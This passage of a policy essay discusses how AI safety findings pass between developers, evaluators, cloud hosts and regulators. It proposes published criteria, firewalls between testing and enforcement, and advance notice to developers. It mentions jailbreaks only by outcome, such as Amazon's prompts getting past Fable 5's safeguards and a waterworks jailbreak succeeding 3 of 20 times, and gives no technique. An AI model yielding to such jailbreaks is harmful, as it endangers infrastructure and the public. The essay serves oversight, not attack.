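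If the law required every evaluator to report, a developer would gain nothing by switching evaluators. Under private agreements, where access is voluntary, a developer can pick whichever evaluator promises the most discretion. Larch did something similar when it replaced the testing firm that had gone to CAISI.

Evaluators also need to be able to trust the developer, because it controls which logs they see and could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would let evaluators test the company's explanation of an incident.

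### Developers and their cloud hosts

A cloud provider can learn a lot about an AI developer it serves. It knows how much computing power the developer rents and may be able to tell when a large training run begins. If it sells the developer's models to its own customers, it can see how demand changes after a launch. The model weights may also be stored on its machines, though encryption and access rules can keep its staff from reading them.

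Regulators have worried about this before. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Lina Khan, then its chair, said the agency was examining whether such ties let dominant firms "gain privileged access" in ways that harmed competition (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The FTC's 2026 inquiry concerns risks to consumers instead (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), so it may reveal little about what hosts can see.

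Amazon apparently found the flaw in Fable 5 without special access. According to Nolan, its researchers got past the safeguards with a series of prompts, and an ordinary customer could have typed the same ones. A contract that protected only what Amazon learned by hosting the model would probably not have covered the finding.

Confidentiality clauses in commercial contracts usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. They often require a company that receives a legal demand to warn the other side before disclosing anything, if the law allows it. The exception would cover a response to a subpoena but not a voluntary phone call to an official. The relevant terms between Amazon and Anthropic don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they restricted what Amazon could say. The 2015 cyber act might protect a host that shared technical details of a jailbreak,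 but only if a jailbreak counts as the kind of threat the act covers.

No general rule seems to require a host to tell a developer before going to officials. Amazon did tell Anthropic about the flaw, but a developer told about a flaw may not know that the Treasury Secretary will hear about it too. Amazon says it keeps the details of its security discussions with governments private, so a developer might never learn exactly what its host told officials.

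Developers could ask for contracts that give them advance notice of safety reports. For example, Larch's host could promise to send Larch a copy of any report at least a day before sending it to officials, unless harm was imminent or the report accused Larch of a crime. Larch could then correct a mistake, and the host would still be free to report.

### What the public can check

The public has a stake in all these relationships but sees little of them. A developer will share more about a dangerous flaw if attackers and competitors can't read the report, but secrecy can also hide favouritism. Suppose Larch and a competitor have the same jailbreak, and an official gives the competitor a week to fix it but restricts Larch's model that evening. If the competitor's case stays secret, nobody outside the government can tell that the official treated them differently.

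The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many of its details remain confidential. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public.

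Congress has also worked on AI in private. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" after promising bipartisan legislation in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that these forums gave technology executives extraordinary access while outsiders could not assess their claims. They note that even the 9/11 Commission recognised the need for public hearings. Their argument is stronger for general rules than for technical reports. Senators can discuss in public how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, and doing so need not reveal how any particular jailbreak works.

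### Criteria, firewalls and notice

Three remedies would each address a different weakness in how the government handles safety information.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Impartiality: outsiders could compare similar cases | Officials could apply the criteria unevenly |
| A firewall between testing and enforcement | Restraint: testers couldn't pass on everything they saw | Enforcers might act on too little information |
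| Notice to the developer | Competence: the developer could correct errors | The developer might use the time to delay |

Published criteria would work best if the government also published what it did in each case. For example, it could say that it had received two reports of serious jailbreaks, restricted one model and given the other developer a week to fix the flaw, and explain why. If only a few companies could be involved, it might have to wait to publish this until both developers had fixed the flaw.

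Under a firewall, CAISI's staff could send a finding to the export-control bureau only if it exceeded a set level of severity. They would have to send the whole result, so the bureau would learn that the waterworks jailbreak in the first Larch example succeeded in only 3 of 20 tries. The bureau would not receive informal remarks Larch's engineers made during testing. The firewall would be more credible if CAISI moved out of the Commerce Department, where one secretary oversees both offices.

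Sharing findings informally with the White House could defeat a firewall, because staff there could pass them to any agency. The firewall also wouldn't stop the FTC from demanding an evaluator's files. Congress could require the FTC to ask the developer for the information first and go to the evaluator only if the developer's answer was incomplete.

Giving the developer notice would suit partner reports and test results better than whistleblowing, because a developer that learned the details of an employee's allegation might work out who had made it. Officials would also need to be able to act before giving notice in an emergency. In the June case, Anthropic says it got 90 minutes' notice and no details. With a day's notice and a copy of the evidence, it could have run Amazon's prompts on weaker models and shown officials the results before they decided whether to restrict Fable 5.
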